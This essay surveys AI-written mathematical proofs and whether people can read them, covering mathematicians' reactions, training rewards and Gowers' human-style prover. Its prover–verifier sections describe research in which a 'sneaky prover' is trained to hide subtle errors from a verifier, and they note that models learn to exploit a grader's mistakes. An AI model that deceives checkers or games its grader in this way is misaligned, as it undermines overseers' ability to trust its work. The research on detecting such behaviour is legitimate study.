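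Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the result, largely because the Lean code had compiled. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written.

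Buckmaster isn't a neutral reader. He had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and he believes OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denies having used it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied heavily on AI and published in a hurry, and Buckmaster says their own write-up isn't very good either, although its introduction contains all the key ideas. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained those ideas to Terence Tao over the phone in half an hour. So a proof written with heavy use of AI can still be explained, at least when one of its authors understands it and is talking to an expert.

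By the end of October, mathematicians were still trying to follow OpenAI's manuscript. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had shown that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

### Hundreds of manuscripts, and one that nobody outside can read

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) went through the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 main results, which roughly matches the 42% if that figure refers to manuscripts (42% of 722 is about 303).

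By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Lee says the three withdrawn papers shared an elementary error. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, and seventeen is a small fraction of 722. But four days is very little time to read hundreds of research papers, so this count is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Leech and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

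The longest proof they describe, at 199 pages, is about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement of its theorem takes only nine lines and uses mathlib's own definition of the function, so an expert can quickly see what Lean has checked. In the New York Times article *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human author would get an instant Fields Medal for the proof. A senior colleague of Lee's looked up another of the papers, on one of his favourite problems, and found it unintelligible. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

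Readers have little information about where the ideas came from, because only ten of the proofs come with the prompts OpenAI used and a summary of what the model tried. Another major result concerns whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof depends on two further unconfirmed manuscripts from the same release.

Then on 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize problem. The problem asks whether a theory that physicists use every day has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until they release it, outsiders cannot check it or learn from it. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October criticised this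 kind of secrecy.

### What readers complain about

Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives the most detailed list of faults. He writes that AI proofs have nearly flawless spelling, grammar and formatting, but often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most interesting and novel parts, or even obscure them. He says they also frequently fail to connect the result with earlier work, or to give an overview that lets readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. Gómez-Serrano similarly complained that the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea contributes to the rest.

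Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, writes more bluntly in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that AI solutions are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated" and full of elaborate calculations and needless complications. He grants that such a solution may be correct and contain important new ideas. He adds that human work often goes through a similar stage, but that mathematicians try hard not to leave it in that state.

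The reviewers in the August audit complained of too little detail. They cited the compressed passages in Chapter 8 and an optimisation in Chapter 10 that is described as "direct" without the steps being shown. This is compatible with what Tao says, because a proof can explain the easy steps at length and still leave out detail in the hard ones. Reviewers of Chapter 5 were satisfied with the mathematics but wanted the new constructions separated more clearly from the established methods they build on.

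Critics disagree about the cause. The Fields medallists who published an open letter in September blame haste, which they say leaves no time to write a proof up properly, isolate its new ideas or cite earlier work. Buckmaster's account of his own rushed paper supports them. Gamburd blames training that rewards correctness but not legibility, though this is conjecture, since he has no inside knowledge of how OpenAI trained its models. More time would help if haste is the problem, but a training problem would require developers to change what they reward.

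### What readers praise

Some AI proofs read well. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, graders found Google DeepMind's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow, according to the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar. But Olympiad solutions are short, and the graders already know how to solve the problems.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, is closer to what mathematicians do. Tao describes its second batch, in which experts refereed the work of four AI systems on ten problems, judging both correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution the referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. AI systems can therefore sometimes write up research mathematics well enough to satisfy a referee, but because one good solution out of four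 was enough to count, the result doesn't measure how well a typical AI proof reads.

Several mathematicians also say that AI arguments have taught them something. Noga Alon said the unit distance proof applies sophisticated tools "in an elegant and clever way". Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when considering whether the proof has improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry, because it shows that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people had suspected. *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (Ars Technica, 2026) quotes Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. OpenAI picked some of these remarks for its announcement, and they praise the idea more than the model's write-up. All three are among the nine people who rewrote the proof, so they had worked through it far more thoroughly than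 an ordinary reader would.

Gowers proposed a higher standard in August, according to Gamburd. He said that AI's successes had mostly been counterexamples and that he was waiting for theorems whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". In the October release, however, only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, by the count of Leech and colleagues. Few people had yet had time to understand the methods well enough to judge whether they come to seem natural.

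### What is mathematics for?

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists including Tao, Maynard and Scholze published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warn, as Tao does in his essay, that AI can solve problems without producing that understanding. They fear that if AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, solutions will accumulate without mathematicians to develop the ideas in them, and those ideas will "never become fully alive". More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

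Cohn gives a practical argument for the same priority. People who lack understanding usually can't tell which question they need answered, so an answer alone rarely helps them. He thinks an impenetrable write-up is "barely progress at all", and that even a clear and beautiful one is only a small part of advancing human understanding.

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he understood that topic much better when he was later taught it. He accepts that people learn a great deal from working on problems, whether or not they solve them, but he objects to the letter's ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand,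 while others, himself included, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both and doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, challenges the signatories in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, people can build on a formally verified machine proof in the same way. The comparison is fair for using a theorem but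 less convincing for its proof, because specialists understand parts of the classification and can explain them to others, whereas nobody was known to have read the whole Navier–Stokes manuscript.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to calls to keep AI away from certain problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says the purpose of research is to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding experience. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but decline because they value the slow process of discovery. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he argues, anyone who wants to exclude AI from them has to explain how that benefits the public.

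Juhász's argument is strong against a ban, but the medallists' letter does not ask for one. His comparison with medicine is less helpful for judging whether proofs need to be readable. A drug can cure patients even if nobody knows how it works, but a proof in pure mathematics benefits others mainly through the ideas they can take from it. Juhász himself relies on this when he says that a "checkable, human-readable proof" makes new techniques available for study. The unit distance proof made its techniques available with help from nine experts, while the Navier–Stokes manuscript had hardly begun to do so.

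The letter's other critic on Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan of LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but thinks mathematicians should look at their own institutions, which hire and promote people largely for what they publish. Cohn makes the related point that mathematicians get less credit for digesting and polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they end up understanding it better than the person or AI that found it.

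## Can training make a model write solutions that people can check?

Gamburd attributed the unreadable Navier–Stokes manuscript to training that rewards correctness but not legibility. Outsiders cannot test that explanation on OpenAI's model, but several groups have trained other models with different rewards and studied how the rewards affected the writing, mostly on much easier mathematics.

### What each reward encourages

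The simplest reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer through faulty logic or lucky errors, and that a problem asking for a proof may have no final answer to compare. This reward also gives the model no reason to write for a reader, because clear working and private shorthand score the same if they end with the same answer.

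The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero only for accuracy and for keeping to a simple format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero suffered from "poor readability, and language mixing". DeepSeek therefore first trained its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and added a reward for staying in one language. The text became more readable, but the language reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" (DeepSeek's paper, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026).

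When a model is rewarded for proofs that a checker such as Lean accepts, it gets no reward for a lucky guess but full reward for any code that compiles. Named lemmas, a sensible order and a short idea in place of a thousand cases don't affect the reward, so the model will learn to use them only if they also help it find proofs. Lean also doesn't check the prose that accompanies the code.

Developers can also ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward. This can reward clear writing, which people often prefer, but people may prefer a wrong solution that reads smoothly to a right one that takes effort to follow. The second model makes mistakes too, and training will teach the first model to exploit them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried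 an extreme version of this at OpenAI. They rewarded a model only for convincing another model that its solutions to school arithmetic problems were correct. In the early rounds, enough of this training drove the first model's accuracy below 20%.

### The working text of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers don't always intend people to read this working, but the effect of rewarding final answers should be easiest to see there.

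Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed each of 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning for questions about which events overlapped in time. Readers rated whether they could follow each step without confusion. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5, another model's summaries of it scored 4.54, and short explanations generated by a program scored 4.84. But when the researchers trained smaller models on the four kinds of text, R1's reasoning gave the best results for three of the four models. Text that is good for training models can evidently be hard for people to read, although these questions are very different from proofs.

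*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg and Sridhar, 2026) used weaker models as readers, giving them incomplete working from stronger models and measuring how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 pieces of working from 12 reasoning models, those from the best-performing models helped the readers least. Scores from openly available reward models, which developers use to grade text during training, did not track how much the working helped. However, the study compared already trained models that differ in many ways, so it can't show that training for accuracy made the working less helpful.

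To see what training does, one has to follow the same model through it, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They remove the final answer from the model's working and ask a second model to infer it, once with the question and once without. If the second model gives the same answer both times, they count the working as sufficient. Working that says "subtract 5 from 12 and double the result" would pass, but "carry out the operations in the order given" would fail.

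Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only final answers, and sufficiency fell on 17 of them. On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its working shrank to a vague plan. On geometry puzzles, the working improved and included actual slopes and equations of lines. Yu and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the model needs the working to reach the answer. Rewarding the answer can't improve written steps that contribute nothing to it. Where sufficiency was low, a model trained to answer without any working usually did about as well.

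Yu and colleagues addressed this by adding sufficiency and a measure of how much the answer depends on the working to the reward. Both improved with no loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that their test is lenient, because working can point to the right answer and still skip steps that a reader would need.

### Grading whole proofs

Another option is to reward the quality of the argument. Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary prose. They first trained a model to grade proofs. They generated proofs for 17,503 contest problems and had mathematicians mark a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has small errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The grading model learned to predict these marks, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's.

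This still let a grader give a bad proof the right mark but invent the reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in a grader's report exist and justify the mark. When they included its score in the grader's reward, the average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before.

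The model that writes proofs then trains against this grader. It also has to assess its own proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the grader's mark plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. When the grader gives a proof 0, the model gets no reward if it gave itself full marks, but 0.24 if it marked the proof as failing and described the faults accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. This rewards the model for fixing faults before submitting and for reporting any that remain.

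Using a lot of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts checked the proofs.

This reward does more for readers than a reward for final answers. A solution with missing details can get at most half marks, and reviewers of OpenAI's August proofs complained about missing detail. The model is also prompted to write a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow". But the marking scheme awards no marks for saying which step matters, explaining where an idea came from, or being brief. It also withholds full marks from a solution that cites a published result without proving it, a rule that would make most research papers impossibly long. A model trained this way could easily learn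 to dwell on trivialities, the habit Tao complains of.

The grader is also as capable as the writer, because one model does both jobs in the final system. It may therefore pass a step with a gap that it can fill but a student could not. Shao and colleagues had experts judge whether the proofs were correct, but did not test how easily anyone could follow them.

### The prover–verifier game

A weaker grader would need to see more of the steps. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in the prover–verifier game, which it adapts from interactive proofs, a long-studied topic in the theory of computation. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover that may be lying tries to convince a weak but honest verifier. The system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover can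 convince it of a false one.

In one of Anil and colleagues' tasks, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover always argues that it does. Through training, the prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it. Verifiers that had trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

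The outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier chooses a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can use any difference between its messages for images with a plus and images without one to reject false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier instead commits to a rule for testing messages before seeing the image, the prover can get true claims accepted only by sending evidence that passes the test. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this second version, in which neither side can do better, are exactly the ones that are complete and sound.

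Kirchner and colleagues used this to train language models to write readable solutions to school word problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover has to solve the problem and explain every step. The sneaky prover has to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads each solution and scores how likely it seems to be correct.

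Each round starts by training the verifier to score right solutions higher than wrong solutions to the same problems. These solutions come from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover, in both roles, then trains to get high scores from the new verifier. Both models return to their original state before the next round, so only the growing collection of solutions carries over.

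The reward works as follows. For a given problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V be the verifier's score for one of them, and let V′ be V minus the average score of the batch. A solution suits the helpful role if its answer is right, and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. The reward is

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role;
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role;
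- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. Here are four possible solutions, with invented scores that average 0.8.

| Solution | V | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with every step | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Right, with steps missing | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
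| Wrong, but looks careful | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong and garbled | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is rewarded only when its answer is right and it shows every step. It is penalised slightly more for a right answer with steps missing than for a wrong one that looks careful, because the reward ranks being convincing above being right. In the mathematical theory, being right comes first. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that follows the theory, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the work.

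This training improves the writing only if the verifier's score depends on the solution's steps, and without a sneaky prover the score may not depend on them. Suppose the verifier trains on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, and all of the right ones but only 4 of the wrong ones are neatly laid out. A verifier that accepts anything neat will judge 96 of the 100 correctly. One that checks the arithmetic but occasionally makes mistakes might judge 95 correctly. Training will therefore favour judging by neatness, and the helpful prover will learn to write neat solutions.

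The sneaky prover then learns to write neat wrong answers, because they score well. In the next round, 25 of these replace half of the 50 wrong solutions, and 2 of the 25 older wrong solutions that remain are also neat. Accepting every neat solution now gives the right verdict on only 73 of the 100, while checking the arithmetic still gives the right verdict on about 95. Training will therefore favour checking the arithmetic, and the helpful prover will have to write steps that pass the check.

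### Results on school problems

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same prover only to get correct final answers. That prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

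With the game, the solutions stayed readable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for a general audience, prints several solutions to the problem about Shawna's father. The original model's solution is two lines long and gives Shawna's age as 3² without explaining why. After five rounds of the game, the prover writes what it is about to calculate, repeats the relevant fact from the question and then multiplies.

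The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. In the first round it multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, which anyone who knows their times tables will notice. By the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake. Verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with new sneaky provers trained using three different rewards. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size resisted all three attacks after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps that the researchers tried. Against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size, some attacks kept working until the fourth round.

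To test whether people could check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 checkers and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The checkers could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and they were not told whether their judgements were right. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, in random order, from the original model, the prover trained only for correct answers, and the helpful prover after each round of training. Each person worked for at most four hours, to limit the effects of practice and tiredness. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four checkers who did no better than chance.

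People judged the original model's solutions reliably. With solutions from the prover trained only for correct answers, they became slower and less accurate, and according to OpenAI made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check would be most useful. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. This is good evidence that the game preserved legibility while accuracy rose, because the study had plenty of judgements, a random order and a sensible comparison.

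The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became worse at judging its solutions as training went on, but this finding comes from an earlier pilot with 10 checkers. The checkers had a minute per solution and saw solutions from the training rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the checkers may have improved with practice or grown tired. Of these, only tiredness could explain the decline, because practice would have made the checkers more accurate.

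These results date from 2024 and come from testing models on problems for schoolchildren. The models were far weaker than those that now prove new theorems. Some of the later work is theoretical. In 2025, for example, Hammond and Adam-Day followed Anil and colleagues in asking when the stable outcomes of such games amount to valid proof systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which describes their work, observes that most work on checking models' outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. That assumption doesn't hold for people given 45 seconds to check a solution, who make many mistakes.

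### The legibility tax

The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but OpenAI says its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a prover trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other, and this 20-point gap is the legibility tax. If both reports are right, the original model's accuracy was about 40%.

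One likely reason for the legibility tax is that the model has to find the answer in the same text that the verifier has to check. Mathematicians usually try things out on scratch paper and write the paper afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues suggested a similar split, with one model solving the problem and another turning its working into something readable. They thought their own figures might therefore overstate the tax.

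Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions and must keep their final answers. The game is now between the translator and the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator earns points for making the solver's correct solutions convincing. When the solver is wrong, the reward is reversed, so a translation that the verifier scores above average loses points. In its sneaky role, the translator is given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before.

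They tested it on 1,024 school problems, with a solver and translator of 7 billion parameters and a verifier of 1.5 billion.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But a translator that just copied the last line of every solution would do equally well, so this result doesn't show whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them on people.

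The comparison with the ordinary game is also doubtful. The prover in that game lost about 35 points in Kim and Lee's experiment, against 20 in OpenAI's. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of the loss. A fair test would let it reason first. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a single small model kept its accuracy while its working became easier to use, which suggests that the loss of accuracy is sometimes avoidable without a translator. But a strong model judged that working, so it did not need to be as easy to follow.

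Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so the translator may add steps that the solver never used. This hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right, because a valid argument supports the answer even if the solver didn't use it, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the solver found the answer.

### From a weak model to a person

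The method uses a small model in place of a human reader. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well this worked, but their experiments also show that it can fail. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover's writing degenerated. One of its solutions to the problem about Shawna's father contains the phrase "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels", followed by much more like it, and ends with the conclusion that somebody paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly. Verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar training behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have improved the results at the extremes. Still, a developer could not have known in advance which verifier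 size would produce text that suits people.

A sound verifier doesn't guarantee that people can check the solutions either. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded provers only for being convincing and retrained the verifiers on the resulting solutions. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but human checkers got no better at judging the solutions. The finding about human checkers comes from the same flawed pilot.

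Small models can also read twenty pages of routine algebra without the boredom a person would feel, so training with a small verifier does little to make the prover leave any of it out. Roytburg and Sridhar found that working that helps weak models finish a task also tends to help them check it. The link was weaker when the working relied on facts than when it consisted of mathematical or logical steps, and research papers contain a lot of both.

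Concluding that people understand a solution because they can check it is a bigger step, and Kirchner and colleagues do not claim this. They distinguish legibility from explanation, and say that their definition of checkability may leave out part of what we want from legibility. A checker who correctly presses "True" within 45 seconds has shown that the steps were easy to verify, but might still fail a proof comprehension test on the same text. For the sum of the first n whole numbers, the game would reward the induction proof, since a small verifier can check its one line of algebra. It would also reward the pairing proof if the verifier accepted it, but would give no extra reward for showing why the formula holds.

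The time limit is another stand-in, meant to put the checkers at the kind of disadvantage a person would have when reading the work of a much more capable system. Without it, they could presumably have solved most of these problems themselves in a few minutes. But running out of time on easy arithmetic is different from being unable to see why a lemma is true after a week of trying. A layout that saves the arithmetic checker ten seconds may not help a mathematician who is stuck in that way.

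Nobody appears to have published an attempt to use a prover–verifier game on research-level proofs. Kirchner and colleagues used school problems, as did Kim and Lee. Shao and colleagues did train on proofs, but they used contest problems and a grader as strong as the writer, and they mention research mathematics only as a hope.

The game is hard to extend to proofs because it requires knowing which solutions are right. On school problems, the final answer shows this. In a proof, the question already gives the conclusion, so a sneaky prover could give a flawed argument for a true theorem and still end on the right line. Someone would therefore have to check the argument itself. Experts could do this, but slowly. Lean would be faster, but it could only check proofs that someone had already formalised, and the formal version may differ from the prose. Kim and Lee's translator would also need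 a new definition of faithfulness, because every proof of a theorem reaches the same conclusion.

It is also unclear which model should be the weak verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that checking becomes impossible if the verifier knows too little, and a model small enough to stand in for a first-year student may be useless for checking a number theory paper. Contest proofs would be an easier place to start, because DeepSeek has released a model that can grade them and many people can read them.

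## Can a program build proofs that show where the ideas come from?

Reinforcement learning lets a model find a proof in any way it can and then scores the resulting text. Gowers has worked for more than a decade on the opposite approach, which limits a program to steps that a mathematician would naturally take. A plain account of the program's search should then already be a proof that people can follow.

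### A prover limited to human steps

*A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013; journal version 2017) describes a program that proves elementary theorems and writes up the proofs in English. Most of the problems concern metric spaces, which are sets with a distance between any two points. Other programs could already solve all of them, but usually by methods no person would use. In 1996, for example, a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open for six decades, after eight days of computing. Ganesalingam and Gowers think proofs like that one are sequences of rather arbitrary steps that don't show how anyone would have thought of them.

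They therefore gave up the computer's main advantage. They do not let their program run large searches, do heavy calculations, or backtrack (undo a step and try another). This limits it to what they call routine problems, which a good mathematician solves easily without backtracking. On a problem that is too hard, it takes a few sensible steps and stops.

Ganesalingam and Gowers also argue that studying people closely reveals methods that a faster program would never need. One of their examples is a problem about groups that another researcher's program solved in the 1970s. In the version for ordinary numbers, a set contains the difference of any two of its members, and we have to show that it contains −b whenever it contains b. The older program worked backwards. It looked for x and y in the set with x − y = −b, tried b for both, and had to test the equation b − b = −b on an example before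 rejecting it. A person would notice that b is the only number we know to be in the set, so all we can do is subtract it from itself. That puts 0 in the set, so 0 − b, which is −b, is in the set too. The two researchers conclude that, in general, if a fact looks essential and we can apply it in only one way, we may as well apply it, even before we see how it will help.

Their program keeps a list of hypotheses, which it may assume, and a list of targets, which it has to prove. It has 27 types of move in a fixed order of priority, and at each step it makes the highest-priority move it can. Safe moves come first, such as splitting the hypothesis "P and Q" into two separate facts. Expanding a definition comes later, because it can rule out a shorter argument that uses the defined term as it stands. Suspension, in which the program reasons about an object as if it had already chosen it, comes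 near the end, and people also treat it as a last resort.

### The intersection of two open sets

One of the program's problems shows what suspension is for. A set in a metric space is open if, for every point x in the set, there is a radius greater than 0 such that all points closer to x than that radius are also in the set. The problem is to prove that if A and B are open, then so is A ∩ B, the set of points in both.

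A textbook might prove it like this. Let x be in A ∩ B. Since A is open, there is a radius η > 0 such that every point closer to x than η is in A. Since B is open, there is a radius θ > 0 that does the same for B. Let δ = min{η, θ}, the smaller of the two. If the distance d(x, y) is less than δ, it is less than both η and θ, so y is in both A and B. So every point closer to x than δ is in A ∩ B, which is therefore open.

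The choice of δ is a small example of an unmotivated step. It works, but the proof gives it before the reader has any reason to choose it. The program instead leaves δ unknown and collects the conditions that δ has to satisfy. Slightly simplified, its search goes as follows.

| Move | What it may use | What it still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A is open; B is open | A ∩ B is open |
| Expand the target and take a point x | A is open; B is open; x is in A and in B | Some δ > 0 has the property that y is in A ∩ B whenever d(x, y) < δ |
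| Apply both hypotheses to x | y is in A whenever d(x, y) < η; y is in B whenever d(x, y) < θ | The same |
| Suspend δ and take a point y | The same, and d(x, y) < δ | y is in A; y is in B |
| Work backwards from the targets | d(x, y) < δ | d(x, y) < η; d(x, y) < θ |
| Work backwards again | Nothing more needed | δ ≤ η; δ ≤ θ |

The program now only has to find a positive number no larger than either η or θ. It takes min{η, θ} from its small library of definitions, basic facts and standard solutions rather than deriving it, but by this point few readers would ask where the minimum came from.

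The search also shows what the textbook proof leaves out. We can see that any smaller positive number would work as well as the minimum. We can also see why the argument can fail for infinitely many open sets, since they put infinitely many conditions on δ and perhaps no positive number satisfies them all. For example, the open intervals from −1/n to 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, have only the point 0 in common, and the set containing just that point isn't open.

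Computer scientists call an unknown of this kind a metavariable. The program has to keep track of what each metavariable may depend on. Here δ has to work for every y, so it may depend on x but not on y. If the program didn't track this, it could pick a different δ for each y and "prove" something false.

### What readers made of the write-ups

Each type of move has a template sentence with gaps for the program to fill in. The program puts these sentences in the order of the moves, then removes repetition in a second pass. For example, if one sentence has just established that x is in A, the next can begin "Therefore, since A is open" without repeating that reason. The write-up for the open sets ends with "We may therefore take δ = min{η, θ} and we are done". The same search always produces the same text, so Ganesalingam and Gowers could not run the program repeatedly and pick the best version.

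To test the results, they asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to write proofs for five of the problems, without telling them why. In March 2013 Gowers posted all fifteen write-ups on his blog in random order, without mentioning a program. Readers commented and gave points for clarity and style, and he held back the comments until the end so that readers would not influence one another. Nobody suspected that a computer had written some of the proofs, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because readers with no reason to think of a computer were unlikely to mention one.

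For most of the problems, readers preferred the human write-ups. Their main complaints about the program's write-ups were that they never used open balls (the usual shorthand for all the points within some distance of x), didn't restate the goal after expanding a definition, and explained at length how the program had found objects such as min{η, θ}.

The last complaint is awkward for anyone who wants motivated proofs, because the explanation readers disliked was the part that showed where the idea came from. They evidently found it tedious on such an easy problem. Ganesalingam and Gowers planned to give later programs two styles of output, an account of the search and an ordinary proof. For the ordinary proof, the program would work out δ first and then announce it, as the textbook does.

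In a second test, Gowers told readers that a program had written one of the three write-ups of each problem and asked them to vote on which one. They could say they were certain, unsure, or had no idea. They cast 2,803 votes, including 1,260 on the problem about open sets. The share of votes that correctly picked the program's write-up ranged from 43% to 61%, depending on the problem. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so readers could often tell, but not reliably. In 8% to 18% of the votes on each problem, readers said they were certain that a human write-up was the computer's.

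The test has flaws that could have made the program either easier or harder to identify. Every proof by the program ended with "we are done", and many voters noticed. But a link from Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, brought in many voters partway through, and some of them may rarely have read proofs. Ganesalingam and Gowers conclude only that the output isn't obviously a computer's, which is fair.

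Neither test measured whether readers understood a proof, or whether they could say where a step came from, which Morris's definition of a motivated proof requires. Resembling human writing is also a doubtful goal here, because mathematicians often leave out where their ideas came from.

### The rules of a structured motivated proof

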